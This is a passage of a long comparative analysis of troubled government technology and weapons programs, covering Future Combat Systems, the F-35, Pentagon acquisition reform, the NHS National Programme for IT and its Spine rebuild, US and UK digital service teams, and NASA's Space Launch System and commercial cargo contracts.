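Trailblazer shows that having good engineers on staff isn't enough. NSA probably had more technical talent than any other agency, but the people who understood the problem best had no authority over the program, and their managers treated them as rivals. Apollo's managers, by contrast, used their own engineers to choose the design and check the contractors' work.

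The FBI's team also didn't have to invent anything. By 2004 the FBI expected it could adapt existing commercial software for its next case system. A small team can build ordinary software quickly because other people have already solved most of the technical problems, so the team mainly has to learn what users need. Trailblazer's designers had to learn that too, but they also had to find meaning in a volume of communications that few organizations had ever tried to process.

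## Software in weapons: Future Combat Systems and the F-35, 2001–2026

When an early release of Sentinel knocked out the FBI's network, the team fixed the fault and carried on. Engineers who write software for a fighter jet can't work that way, because the software helps fly the aircraft. They have to test each release, and everything else the new code might affect, in a laboratory and then in the air. This testing slowed two of the most expensive weapon programs in American history. The Pentagon canceled the Army's Future Combat Systems after spending about $18 billion on it. The F-35 fighter arrived years late and far over budget, but the American armed forces now have more than 800 in service.

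### Why code sets the schedule

A fighter pilot in the 1960s worked out where the enemy was from a radar screen and the radio. In an F-35, software does much of this by combining data from radar, cameras and other aircraft into one picture. Mechanics also depend on software to identify which parts need replacing.

The work of testing such systems grows faster than the number of parts. Two devices that exchange data have one connection to test, ten have up to 45, and the 18 systems in the first plan for Future Combat Systems had up to 153. Not every pair exchanges data, but if engineers change a format that all the devices share, they may have to repeat many of the tests. One late piece of code can therefore delay hardware that was finished long before.

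Software still causes delays in newer programs. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* lists the time needed to finish software among the reasons the Air Force's T-7 training jet is late. It also reports that the price of a sensor for missile-warning satellites rose by about $340 million, which GAO attributed to complex software and engineering problems.

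### Future Combat Systems

In October 1999 the Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, announced that the Army should be able to send a combat brigade anywhere in the world within four days. Abrams tanks weigh around 70 tons each, so a brigade equipped with them normally travels by ship. Future Combat Systems was supposed to replace heavy armor with vehicles of about 20 tons, light enough to fly in a C-130 transport plane. The plan included eight kinds of crewed vehicle, along with drones, ground robots, sensors and missile launchers.

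A 20-ton vehicle can't carry enough armor to survive a direct hit from a tank, so the Future Combat Systems planners hoped to avoid the hit. Drones and sensors would find the enemy first, a wireless network would show every crew where the enemy was, and someone would fire from a safe distance. Crews would rely on the network for protection that armor couldn't provide, so a crew that lost its connection would be in serious danger.

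In 2002 the Army and DARPA hired Boeing, with SAIC as its partner, as lead systems integrator for Future Combat Systems. The Army doubted that it had enough engineers to manage such a complicated program, so it let the two companies help write the requirements and choose the subcontractors. GAO warned in 2007 that the Army was working so closely with the companies that it might have trouble judging their work independently.

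When development began in 2003, the Army expected Future Combat Systems to need 33.7 million lines of code. By 2008 the estimate had reached 95.1 million, according to GAO. Much of this was commercial or reused code, but engineers still had to make it work together. GAO also found that, five years into development, only two of the program's 44 critical technologies had reached the maturity it recommends for the start of development. The radios that would carry the network came from separate programs, which were late too.

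The estimated cost of Future Combat Systems rose from about $92 billion to about $160 billion, even though the Army cut the number of systems from 18 to 14. Independent estimators at the Pentagon thought the program would cost more than $200 billion.

Meanwhile, the Army was fighting in Iraq, where roadside bombs destroyed lightly armored vehicles and knowing the position of enemy tanks was little help. Designers added armor, and the planned vehicles grew to nearly 30 tons. They could no longer be flown in a C-130 as Shinseki had intended, which removed the main reason for making them light.

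In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates said he would cancel the Future Combat Systems vehicles, partly because their design did not reflect what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon ended the whole program in June. The Army tried to save some of the robots, sensors and network equipment by giving them to infantry brigades, but testers found them unreliable, and the Army had dropped most of them by 2011.

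The Army later asked the RAND Corporation, a research organization, what had gone wrong. In *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program*, Pernin and colleagues (2012) concluded that the Army had set ambitious requirements before it knew whether they were feasible, and that the requirements were so interdependent that relaxing one affected many others. They also thought the Army had too few people of its own who could engineer a system on this scale, though they found some of the program's technology and experience worth keeping.

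Critics often blame the lead systems integrator, the team of Boeing and SAIC, and Congress restricted such contracts while the program was still running. A stronger government team might have noticed sooner that the technologies weren't ready, and it could have recommended cancellation with less bias than companies whose revenue depended on continuing. But Boeing and SAIC did not come up with the idea of fighting from 20-ton vehicles, and a government team couldn't have made vehicles that light survive a large roadside bomb.

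### Building the F-35 before finishing the tests

The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 in October 2001. The company would build one version for ordinary runways, one for aircraft carriers, and one that could land vertically, for the Marines. All three would share most of their software, which has more than 8 million lines of code on the aircraft alone.

Lockheed Martin began building F-35s for the military in 2007, when flight testing had barely started. This overlap, which the Pentagon calls concurrency, keeps a factory busy and can get aircraft to pilots sooner. However, if testers find a crack or a faulty part, mechanics have to repair every aircraft already built. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice" in 2012. The Pentagon did not formally approve full-rate production until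 March 2024, when Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft.

Concurrency and iterative development both give users early versions. But an iterative team keeps those versions small and cheap to change, and it can send a software fix to every user overnight, while fixing a thousand jets can take years.

The Navy made a similar mistake with its Constellation-class frigate. GAO reports that the Navy ordered six ships, for more than $3.4 billion, before finishing the basic design. In November 2025 it stopped work on four of them.

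### ALIS, the maintenance software

The F-35 came with the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which was supposed to track every aircraft's parts, schedule repairs and order spares. It held an electronic history for each important part. If a part arrived with a missing or incorrect record, ALIS could mark a safe aircraft as unfit to fly.

GAO found in 2020 that squadron leaders sometimes flew jets that ALIS had marked as not ready to fly. Mechanics kept their own records by hand, and one Air Force unit estimated that such extra work took more than 45,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about 22 people at 2,000 hours each. Squadrons also struggled to take the servers on deployments because they were so bulky.

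In January 2020 the Pentagon announced that it would replace ALIS by the end of 2022 with a new system, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). It missed that date and began replacing ALIS gradually instead. Squadrons first received smaller, faster servers that still ran the old software. This plan was less ambitious, but it gave mechanics some benefit early and avoided the kind of all-at-once switch that caused OCX to fail.

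### Technology Refresh 3 and Block 4

The Pentagon has been trying to add weapons, better sensors and other improvements to the F-35 through a program called Block 4. Most of these upgrades need more computing power than the original aircraft had, so Lockheed Martin first had to install new computers, memory and cockpit displays, a package known as Technology Refresh 3.

The new hardware went into production aircraft before its software was stable. From July 2023 the Pentagon refused to accept these jets, so Lockheed Martin parked them. Deliveries resumed a year later only because the Pentagon agreed to take jets with partial software that pilots could use for training. It withheld $5 million per jet until they could fly in combat, and had accepted 36 by September 2024 (Losey, 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*), which puts the total withheld at $180 million.

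Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days. Allison (2026), in *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, takes these figures from GAO's 2025 review. The year-long pause in deliveries must account for much of the delay, since many of those aircraft had been waiting in storage. Technology Refresh 3 was about three years behind schedule and had a budget of $1.9 billion.

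Throughout this period, the Pentagon also paid contractors incentive fees to deliver on time. GAO found that it paid hundreds of millions of dollars in these fees, and that the contractor could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still collect part of the fee.

Block 4 has done worse. It is at least $6 billion over budget and five years late, according to GAO findings that Pugliese (2026) cites in *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?* The Pentagon has also decided to include fewer improvements than it first planned. Some improvements need more electricity and cooling than the current engine can provide, and the engine upgrade had only reached a design review in September 2026.

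A delayed upgrade can leave new aircraft incomplete. Lockheed Martin has delivered six F-35Bs to the Marines without radars because the new radar isn't ready, according to Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars*. *Six brand new F-35Bs entered service without radar* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these jets carry lead weights instead and that the radar won't arrive until 2028. Mechanics must also upgrade older aircraft, and in June 2026 a Navy depot finished converting its first F-35Bs to Technology Refresh 3.

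More recent official figures on production and Block 4 exist, but they aren't public. GAO completed its latest review on June 25, 2026, and the Pentagon blocked its release by marking it as controlled information. This had not happened in more than 20 years of reviews, according to South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). Four congressional committees received the review, but everyone else has to rely on the 2025 figures, which may be better or worse than the current ones.

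### What the $250 billion covers

GAO says the Pentagon completed the original F-35 development program more than a decade late and $250 billion over budget. Readers could easily take this to mean that development alone exceeded its budget by that much.

GAO doesn't break the number down, but it closely matches the rise in the estimated cost of acquiring the entire American fleet, which includes developing the aircraft, buying them and building facilities for them. In 2001 the Pentagon expected to pay $233 billion for 2,866 aircraft. After the production decision in March 2024, it expected to pay about $485 billion for roughly 400 fewer, an increase of $252 billion.

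These sums include inflation, which accounts for part of the growth, especially since the Pentagon now plans to keep buying F-35s until the mid-2040s. The $250 billion increase is also largely a forecast, because the United States has over 800 F-35s and plans to buy about 1,700 more. That forecast has risen since 2023, when GAO put the increase at $183 billion.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) puts the cost of flying and maintaining the American fleet through 2088 at $1.6 trillion, which is not included in the $250 billion. The $1.6 trillion excludes the cost of developing and buying the jets, though news reports often give it as the price of the whole program.

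### What the aircraft can do

The F-35 is hard to detect on radar, and it can find targets and share them with other forces. The Marines declared their first squadron ready for combat in July 2015, less than 14 years after development began, with software that supported only a few weapons. In June 2025 Israel used F-35s in its air campaign over Iran. It lost no crewed aircraft, although Iran had spent years building up its air defenses. Lockheed Martin has delivered well over 1,200 F-35s to the United States and its allies.

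Demand also remains strong. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin agreed on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more F-35s for American forces, if Congress funds them. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* that production will continue at 156 a year, including aircraft for foreign customers. Strong demand is only moderate evidence that the F-35 is good value, because a country that wants a new Western stealth fighter has no alternative, and the United States would need many years to develop a replacement.

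The F-35's readiness is poor and has been getting worse. Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, the share of time that an American F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent to 44 percent. The share of time it could perform all of them fell from 38 percent to 25 percent. At the 2025 rates, a fleet of 800 would have about 350 aircraft able to perform at least one mission on a typical day, including about 200 able to perform all of them.

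GAO attributes this partly to a shortage of spare parts and a heavy reliance on contractors. The program office now wants an extra $13.7 billion through fiscal 2031 to improve readiness. It had already tried paying contractors for better readiness, but from 2020 to 2023 they could earn part of the fee even when results fell short of the military services' requirements.

By the measures set out earlier, the F-35 failed on cost and schedule but did much better on technical performance and use. Future Combat Systems failed on all four. Both programs relied on enormous amounts of software and immature technology, but an F-35 with half its software was still a stealth aircraft that pilots could fly. The Future Combat Systems vehicles were of little use without the network, so the Army's program had much less to offer soldiers when the network was late.

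### The rest of the Pentagon's weapons

Both programs began more than 20 years ago. The Pentagon has reformed its purchasing rules several times since, but its current programs are not obviously faster. In July 2026 GAO assessed 104 of the most expensive. The Pentagon expects these to cost more than $2.4 trillion to develop and buy, excluding classified programs and the cost of operating the weapons. A year earlier, GAO counted 106 programs with a slightly lower total cost.

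Some headlines have turned GAO's average of over 12 years into 12 years of delay, but it measures the whole time from a program's start to its first usable capability. Of the 104 programs, 75 are conventional major programs, and GAO divides them as follows:

| Status of the program | Number | Average time from start to first capability |
|---|---|---|
| Has delivered a first capability | 43 | 132 months (11 years) |
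| Has not delivered, but has a public date | 17 | 149 months (12.4 years) |
| Has no date, or has a classified one | 15 | Unknown |

The 12-year figure appears to cover the 17 programs that have not yet delivered. The average for those programs and the 43 that have delivered is about 11.4 years.

The true figure for current programs is probably higher than 12.4 years. Six programs have no date for their first capability because they are working out new ones, mostly after long delays. Another eight postponed important tests or production decisions in the past year but kept their first-capability dates, which GAO doubts are realistic.

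### The rapid pathway

In 2015 Congress tried to speed up weapons programs by creating the middle tier of acquisition, a route for weapons that the military could prototype or field within five years. Programs on this route skip many of the usual reviews. The Pentagon now plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the largest.

The rapid pathway suits technology that already works. GAO rates technologies on a nine-point scale and considers most of them mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs it reviewed entered the pathway with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Shelby Oakley, the GAO director in charge of this work, said programs increasingly use the pathway to develop technology instead of fielding it, and "this is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster," according to Army Times.

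The Air Force began its program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber under the five-year pathway, and now expects a first capability 14 years after that start. Replacing the Bradley fighting vehicle was one of the goals of Future Combat Systems, and the Army is still trying to do it. Its latest attempt, the XM30, joined the rapid pathway in 2018, but the Army took seven years to identify the vehicle's critical technologies, several of which turned out to be immature.

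GAO contrasts these with the F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison is useful but favors the F-15EX, which is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972. The Air Force could buy it quickly because it asked for little that was new. Requiring every fast program to start with mature technology would prevent many delays, but someone would still have to develop that technology first, and the program's schedule wouldn't include those years.

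GAO recommends this rule anyway, and recommends developing immature technologies in separate efforts. Its case is good, because failing to make one sensor work in a laboratory costs much less than holding up a whole weapon program for that sensor. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendation, but GAO still lists it as open.

### The reform of November 2025

On November 7, 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered another overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. He abolished the system that the services had used to write and approve requirements. Under a strategy issued the same month, officials should manage related weapons as a portfolio instead of one program at a time, use designs whose parts they can replace separately, and consider users' feedback when they judge a company's proposal. Congress put some similar changes into law.

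This reform addresses real problems. Future Combat Systems might have changed course sooner if its requirements had been easier to revise, and an official in charge of a portfolio could move money from a failing program to a better one. But it is too early to know whether the reform works, because most of GAO's 2026 data describe programs that began under the old rules.

Earlier reforms had similar aims, and GAO blames both policy and culture for their limited effect. The Pentagon's rules still treat iterative development mainly as a method for software, so officials building a ship or a missile can ignore it. Nearly all the policy changes GAO recommended on this subject in 2022, 2023 and 2024 remain undone. The Pentagon also must plan its budgets years ahead, which encourages officials to commit money before they know whether a weapon is practical, and to spend it before another program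 can take it.

Programs can also follow a reform without changing much. Of the 48 programs GAO surveyed about their methods, 45 said they used, or planned to use, feedback from the people who would operate the weapon. Only 13 had or planned a formal agreement to keep those people involved throughout development, and only 16 had produced or planned a first version that met all of GAO's criteria for a minimum viable product.

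The Pentagon is attempting this reform while losing staff. Most of the programs in the survey reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most were not replacing the people who left. Experienced staff matter because companies can be too optimistic about their own technology. According to Breaking Defense, the Army's program office for a new short-range air defense missile checked the critical technologies itself and found some less mature than Raytheon and Lockheed Martin had reported. Officials suggested that the companies might have used a looser definition of maturity.

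## The NHS National Programme for IT and the in-house digital teams that followed, 2002–2026

In 2003, as the US Army began developing Future Combat Systems, Britain's Department of Health was hiring companies to give every patient in England an electronic medical record. The National Programme for IT needed no new science. Two English hospitals had already used electronic records successfully in the 1990s, as Campion-Awwad, Hayton and colleagues describe in *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2014), a case history by four Cambridge graduate students. But the department wanted them in every hospital within a few years, and in 2011 the government gave up on the program. Some parts worked, including a central system called the Spine, which now carries more than a billion messages a month.

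### One record for every patient

The National Health Service (NHS) is made up of many organizations, though it looks like one to its patients. Semi-independent bodies called trusts run the hospitals, and family doctors, or general practitioners (GPs), run their own practices. In 2002 most trusts and practices kept records mainly on paper, and their computers often couldn't exchange information.

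The program promised two electronic records for each patient. A detailed record would hold the patient's full history for their GP and local hospitals. A summary would list essentials such as allergies, so that staff anywhere in England could safely treat a patient they had never seen.

A 1998 plan had let trusts choose their own systems, but many invested little and progress was slow. In February 2002, Prime Minister Tony Blair backed a centralized approach at a Downing Street seminar. The seminar reportedly lasted an hour and a half, and nobody took minutes. Blair wanted the program delivered in two years. John Pattison, the official in charge, recalled that he "swallowed hard" and agreed to two years and nine months.

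The department divided England into five regions and awarded a ten-year contract for each, worth about £5 billion in total. BT won London, Fujitsu won the South, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) won the North West and West Midlands, and Accenture won the two remaining regions, in the east and north-east. Every trust was due to have a basic system by the end of 2007 and a complete one by 2010.

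### Signing first and consulting later

The department signed all the main contracts within a year, by February 2004, whereas a single large project under Britain's private finance scheme took 27 months on average. Bidders also cut their prices by a total of £6.8 billion between their first and final offers. In *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2006), the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, praised how "quickly" the department had done the purchasing. An earlier draft was harsher, according to Digital Health's *Criticisms of NHS IT programme were cut from NAO report* (2006).

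The contracts seemed to protect taxpayers well because they set fixed prices and let suppliers earn their money only when a system worked. Richard Granger, who ran the program, compared managing contractors to driving a team of huskies, in which the driver shoots a lame dog and feeds it to the others. But the department also made advance payments, which reached £639 million by December 2006 and were covered by bank guarantees or claims on the companies' assets.

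The speed left little time to work out what hospitals needed. Anthony Nowlan, whose job was to involve health professionals, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that officials wrote the specification at "breakneck speed," largely by combining older ones and cutting them down (*Twentieth Report*, 2007). The eight bidders who reached the later stages offered only three software products among them. One was Lorenzo, from the British company iSOFT. A consultant who had worked for several trusts said the buyers chose it from paper descriptions and a few demonstrations of prototypes.

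Officials finished most of the purchasing before they consulted NHS staff widely, because they feared raising expectations they might not meet. In March 2004 Peter Hutton, the program's senior clinical adviser, warned the head of the NHS that it might have bought a product that would not meet its goals. His superiors asked him to consider his position, and he resigned within three weeks. Nowlan had already lost his post after raising similar concerns.

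Both men had reason to resent the program, but Hutton wrote his warning before the worst delays. The department replied that clinicians had helped write much of the specification in workshops. It could not show which requests came from clinicians, because it had lacked the resources to keep track.

### Late software and departing suppliers

The program was due to give 151 hospital trusts new administrative systems by April 2007, but only 18 had them that February. Where iSOFT was the supplier, hospitals received a product that predated the program because iSOFT's new software, Lorenzo, wasn't ready. iSOFT had told investors that Lorenzo was available from early 2004, but the National Audit Office (2008) expected its first release in summer 2008, at three trusts. A review by CSC and Accenture had found "no believable plans" for later releases, according to Digital Health's *NAO planning to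 look again at NPfIT*.

A fixed price protects the buyer only if the supplier would rather finish the job than leave. Accenture set aside $450 million for expected losses and had handed its regions to CSC by January 2007. Granger had threatened to charge any company that left up to half its contract's value, which for Accenture was about £1 billion. The department settled for £63 million. Campion-Awwad and colleagues think it did so to avoid a legal fight and keep good relations with big consultancies.

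Fujitsu's contract ended in 2008 after a dispute over what it covered. Fujitsu wanted more money for what it called new requirements, but the department said most of them were repairs needed to make the system usable. The department paid £151 million for early software at eight hospital trusts and for moving the service to BT, and by 2013 it had spent another £31.5 million on legal costs.

Only BT and CSC remained, and the department had little power to bargain with either. The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) reports that BT's London contract lost all 1,243 GP practices, the ambulance service and about half the hospital trusts, but its price fell by only £73 million, or 7 percent. The department was paying more per hospital because it had finally agreed to adapt the software to each one's needs.

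CSC was years late with Lorenzo, but the department had also broken its side of the contract. It had promised to make 160 trusts available to take the software and couldn't, because it did not control them. By 2013 officials expected only 22 trusts to take Lorenzo and still expected to pay CSC about £2.2 billion, down from £3.1 billion, according to UK Parliament's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013).

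The contracts originally covered 171 general hospital trusts. By March 2011 they covered 122, and suppliers had delivered detailed records systems to 19 of those. The department reported that 91 percent of the hospital software's functions in London and the South had been proven to work, but it counted a function as proven once a single ward or unit in one trust had it.

In September 2011 the government announced that it would speed up the "dismantling" of the program. It separated the component projects and gave each its own manager, but it had to honor the existing contracts, so the spending continued.

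### What the billions bought

Press accounts have given the program's cost as anything from £6 billion to more than £12 billion. Most of the variation comes from what each figure includes. The last official estimate of costs and benefits is in the Department of Health's *Final benefits statement* (2013). All of these figures use 2004–05 prices:

| Amount | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
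| £6.2 billion | National Audit Office, 2006 | The main contracts signed in 2003 and 2004 |
| £12.4 billion | National Audit Office, 2006 | Those contracts plus additions, central management and £3.4 billion of local NHS spending, to 2013–14 |
| £6.4 billion | National Audit Office, 2011 | Actual spending by March 2011 |
| £2.7 billion | National Audit Office, 2011 | The part of that spending that went on detailed records systems |
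| £9.8 billion | Department of Health, 2013 | Forecast cost over the systems' lifetimes, without future Lorenzo costs or the Fujitsu dispute |

The £12.4 billion figure for the program's cost is higher than the earlier £6.2 billion mostly because it uses a wider definition, although some reports in 2006 said that the cost had doubled. The program's real failure was how little it got for the money. The auditors concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on detailed records was not good value, and they had no confidence that the next £4.3 billion would be better spent.

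The department estimated that the whole program had produced £3.7 billion of benefits by March 2012, about half of what it had cost by then. This figure included staff and patients' time as well as cash savings, and detailed records accounted for only £0.5 billion of it. The department expected the systems to produce £10.7 billion of benefits over their lifetimes, slightly more than they would cost. But the National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* pointed out that about two-thirds of that was still a forecast, and that the share was 98 percent in three of the component projects.

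### The parts that worked

The new broadband network was three months ahead of schedule in 2006 and eventually reached every NHS site. A national e-mail service replaced 1,482 local ones. Digital imaging, which the department added in 2004 after meeting with health professionals, let doctors view X-rays on a screen instead of waiting for film. Trusts reported that the average time from starting a scan to completing the clinical report fell from 144 hours to 42. Repeat X-rays fell from about 5 percent to below 1 percent. Other changes in hospitals may have contributed, but film takes time to move and sometimes gets lost, so digital imaging probably caused much of the improvement.

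The same department bought these systems centrally, so central purchasing can't by itself explain the failure of the detailed records. An X-ray viewer does much the same job in every hospital, but a detailed record has to fit the way each ward admits patients, orders tests and prescribes drugs. A national system for booking first hospital appointments partly succeeded. The software worked, but GPs used it for about 52 percent of referrals, against the 90 percent planned.

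### Rebuilding the Spine

The Spine connects the NHS's other systems. It checks who a patient is, holds summary records and passes electronic prescriptions to pharmacies. BT built it and ran it for ten years. By then it had changed so much that nobody had documents clear enough to give a new supplier. The people who understood it worked at the Health and Social Care Information Centre, the NHS's technology agency, so the agency decided to lead the rebuild itself.

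The work took 18 months, according to UKAuthority's *Taking NHS Spine in house and open source*. The agency limited the team to 65 people for the Spine and another 65 for the care records service, and used free, open-source software. The project was in-house mainly in the sense that the agency made the decisions. It hired BJSS, a consultancy in Leeds, to do most of the work, because its own staff lacked some of the skills.

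Hospitals use the Spine day and night, so the switch was dangerous. The team first planned to take it offline for 24 hours, then found a way to cut that to five minutes. The team started rehearsing months ahead, first on paper and then on the real equipment, with a plan divided into ten-minute steps. The new Spine went live in August 2014. Engineers could then change it every week, whereas they had changed the old one every 9 to 12 months.

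The replacement for the GPS control software had also tried to take over from a working system all at once, and failed. The Spine team had an easier job because it was reproducing services its own agency already understood. It also had newer technology, which accounts for some of the savings. The agency estimated the total savings at £21 million a year, and NHS Digital's *NHS Spine reaches one billion monthly transactions* (2018) later put them at £26 million. Both figures come from the organization that did the work, but the Spine's growth is harder to dispute. It was handling over 1.3 billion messages a month when its operators moved it to the cloud in 2023, according to Digital Health's *NHS data centres now fully decommissioned following Spine move to cloud* (2024).

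Outside companies still do some of the work. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, lists a four-year Spine contract with Aire Logic, a Leeds firm. The contract's value has grown from £19 million to £23.75 million.

### Britain's Government Digital Service

The Spine team was following a wider change in policy. In 2011 the British government set up the Government Digital Service, a central team of designers and programmers, partly in reaction to failures like the NHS program. The new service favored small releases, open-source software and contracts below £100 million. In 2012 it launched GOV.UK, which gradually replaced hundreds of government websites.

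GOV.UK worked well because the team controlled the whole product. The team's identity-checking service, Verify, needed other departments to adopt it, but the team had no power to make them, and many preferred their own systems. The government had expected 25 million people to use Verify by 2020, but in early 2019 it had 3.6 million users. The NHS program had run into the same problem getting trusts to adopt its systems.

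In January 2025 a government review found that more than a quarter of central government's systems were outdated. It attributed this to weak leadership, fragmented organizations, poor measurement, uncompetitive pay, and budgets that favor new projects over maintaining old systems. Ministers responded by merging several digital teams into a larger Government Digital Service.

### HealthCare.gov and the US Digital Service

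On October 1, 2013, the US government opened HealthCare.gov, where people in 36 states could buy health insurance. Most visitors couldn't get through, and six people enrolled on the first day. The agency in charge had hired dozens of contractors and taken on combining their work itself, but it had too few engineers who could do that. GAO found in 2014 that the main contract, which was cost-plus, had grown from $56 million to more than $209 million.

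The White House sent in a small group of engineers, several of them from technology companies. They installed tools that showed where the site was failing, met with the contractors every day and fixed the worst faults first. By December most visitors could use the site. About 8 million people had signed up for insurance by mid-April 2014, including those who used sites run by states.

This is good evidence that a few capable engineers can rescue a failing system quickly, much as the FBI's employees did with Sentinel. But the White House had given these engineers unusual authority, and contractors had already built most of the system they repaired.

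In 2014 the US government created two permanent teams. The US Digital Service, in the White House budget office, worked on important public services, and 18F, in the General Services Administration, charged other agencies for its help. GAO reported in 2016 that agencies were generally satisfied with both teams, but that neither had fully measured its results. Both were also tiny compared with the problem. The Digital Service had about 200 people, while federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 percent of it to run existing systems.

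The teams were easy to abolish because no law protected them. On January 20, 2025, President Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service and gave it to Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort. Twenty-one of its staff resigned in protest the next month, and the General Services Administration closed 18F on March 1.

### Federal IT in 2026

GAO has kept federal information technology on its list of high-risk government activities since 2015. Its *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) reports that agencies had carried out about three-quarters of the 1,881 improvements GAO had recommended since 2010, but that projects still too often failed, ran late or contributed little to an agency's work. GAO also found that the White House budget office had become less committed to fixing these problems since 2023.

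In 2017 Congress created a fund that pays agencies to replace old systems and asks them to repay some or all of the money. By June 2025 the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). Agencies expected 24 of these to save $1.06 billion, but those projects had so far saved only $13.5 million. Most of the others had different aims, such as better security.

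It is too early to call the small savings a failure, because 98 percent of the expected total comes from projects whose savings are due in fiscal 2027 or later. But the forecasts already look too high. The Department of Veterans Affairs cut its savings estimate for one project from $210 million to $35 million after realizing it had left out software licenses it would have to keep paying for. Four of the six completed projects that GAO could check saved less than promised.

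## NASA's Space Launch System and Commercial Crew, 2010–2026

The programs above spanned different agencies, countries and decades, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in their results came from management. NASA offers a closer comparison. From 2010 it used cost-plus contracts to build a Moon rocket that it would own, the Space Launch System (SLS). In the same years it paid Boeing and SpaceX fixed prices to develop spacecraft that the companies would own, so that it could buy rides to the International Space Station. SLS first flew about six years late. SpaceX has carried astronauts since 2020, while Boeing has launched a crew only once, in 2024, and its capsule returned without them.

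### A rocket that Congress specified

In early 2010 President Obama proposed canceling Constellation, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon. The Space Shuttle was also about to retire, and thousands of people in states such as Alabama, Florida and Utah worked on one program or the other. Congress responded with the NASA Authorization Act of 2010, which required NASA to build a new heavy rocket and specified much of its design. The rocket had to lift 70 to 100 tons into low orbit at first, and at least 130 tons later. The act also required NASA to use existing contracts, workers and parts wherever practicable and to have the rocket operating by the end of 2016.

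President Kennedy gave NASA a destination and let its engineers choose the method. This time Congress chose much of the method, and the astronauts' planned destination changed in 2017 from an asteroid to the Moon. The Moon program, Artemis, originally aimed to land in 2028. That date had moved up to late 2024 by the time the agency's Office of Inspector General published its audit *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions* (2021). It is now 2028 again.

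NASA had to pay to restart production of the Shuttle's main engines for SLS, even though reusing Shuttle parts had looked like a way to save money. Each SLS uses four of these engines and two longer versions of the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. The engines were reused on the Shuttle but fall into the ocean after an SLS launch, so the 16 NASA had left over were enough for only four launches. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts* (2023) found that the booster and engine contracts alone ran about $6 billion over budget and six years late. According to Payload's *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending*, the auditors criticized both the old designs and the cost-plus contracts.

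These two causes are hard to separate from a third, the lack of competition. Congress steered the work to companies that already had contracts, which left NASA little chance to find out whether anyone else could do it for less.

### What a launch costs

In 2022 Paul Martin, then NASA's inspector general, told a House committee that each of the first four SLS launches would cost $4.1 billion, and called the program's costs "unsustainable." About $2.2 billion of this was for the rocket, and the rest was for the Orion crew capsule, its European-built service module, and ground operations. George Scott, from the same office, later raised the estimate to at least $4.2 billion.

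Scott's estimate, which news stories often treat as the full cost of a launch, excluded the $42 billion NASA had already spent developing the rocket, capsule and ground equipment. Dividing that among four launches would add $10.5 billion to each, for a total of nearly $15 billion. This would overstate the cost per launch if SLS flies for decades. But so far it has flown twice, in November 2022 and April 2026, and NASA must pay much of the workforce whether or not a rocket is ready.

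NASA also ordered upgrades to lift heavier loads: a more powerful upper stage, an adapter to carry cargo beneath Orion, and a taller launch tower. It stopped work on all three in early 2026. NASA OIG's *Interim Memorandum, NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) compares what the contracts promised with what auditors thought would have happened if work had continued:

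| Upgrade and contractor | Original value | Value when work stopped | Projected final cost | Original delivery | Projected delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stage (Boeing) | $962 million | Almost $2 billion | $3.7 billion | March 2021 | November 2028 |
| Cargo adapter (Dynetics) | $131 million | $353 million | $497 million | August 2021 | May 2030 |
| Launch tower (Bechtel) | $383 million | Almost $1.6 billion | $2 billion | March 2023 | December 2026 |

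NASA ordered the launch tower before it had settled the requirements for the upper stage the tower would serve. Bechtel underestimated the job, and the cost-plus contract left NASA to pay for the mistake. Bechtel was also reluctant to use NASA's own experts. The tower had no official baseline for its first five years. Auditors questioned nearly $6 million in performance fees that NASA paid anyway.

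### Paying for cargo by the milestone

NASA had begun trying a different method in 2006. It needed cargo spacecraft to supply the space station after the Shuttle retired, so it offered SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler a set payment for each milestone they met, such as passing a design review. The companies had to raise the rest of the money themselves.

NASA ended its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler in 2007 because the company couldn't raise enough money from investors. NASA had paid it $32 million of a possible $207 million, and used most of the remainder to bring in Orbital Sciences. Milestone payments are attractive mainly because they let an agency stop paying a failing supplier before losing much money.

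In December 2008 NASA ordered 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion, although neither company had flown its cargo ship. SpaceX was nearly out of money and had only just reached orbit, after three failures, with Falcon 1, a much smaller rocket than the cargo flights needed. Its Dragon capsule reached the station in May 2012, and Orbital's ship followed in 2013.

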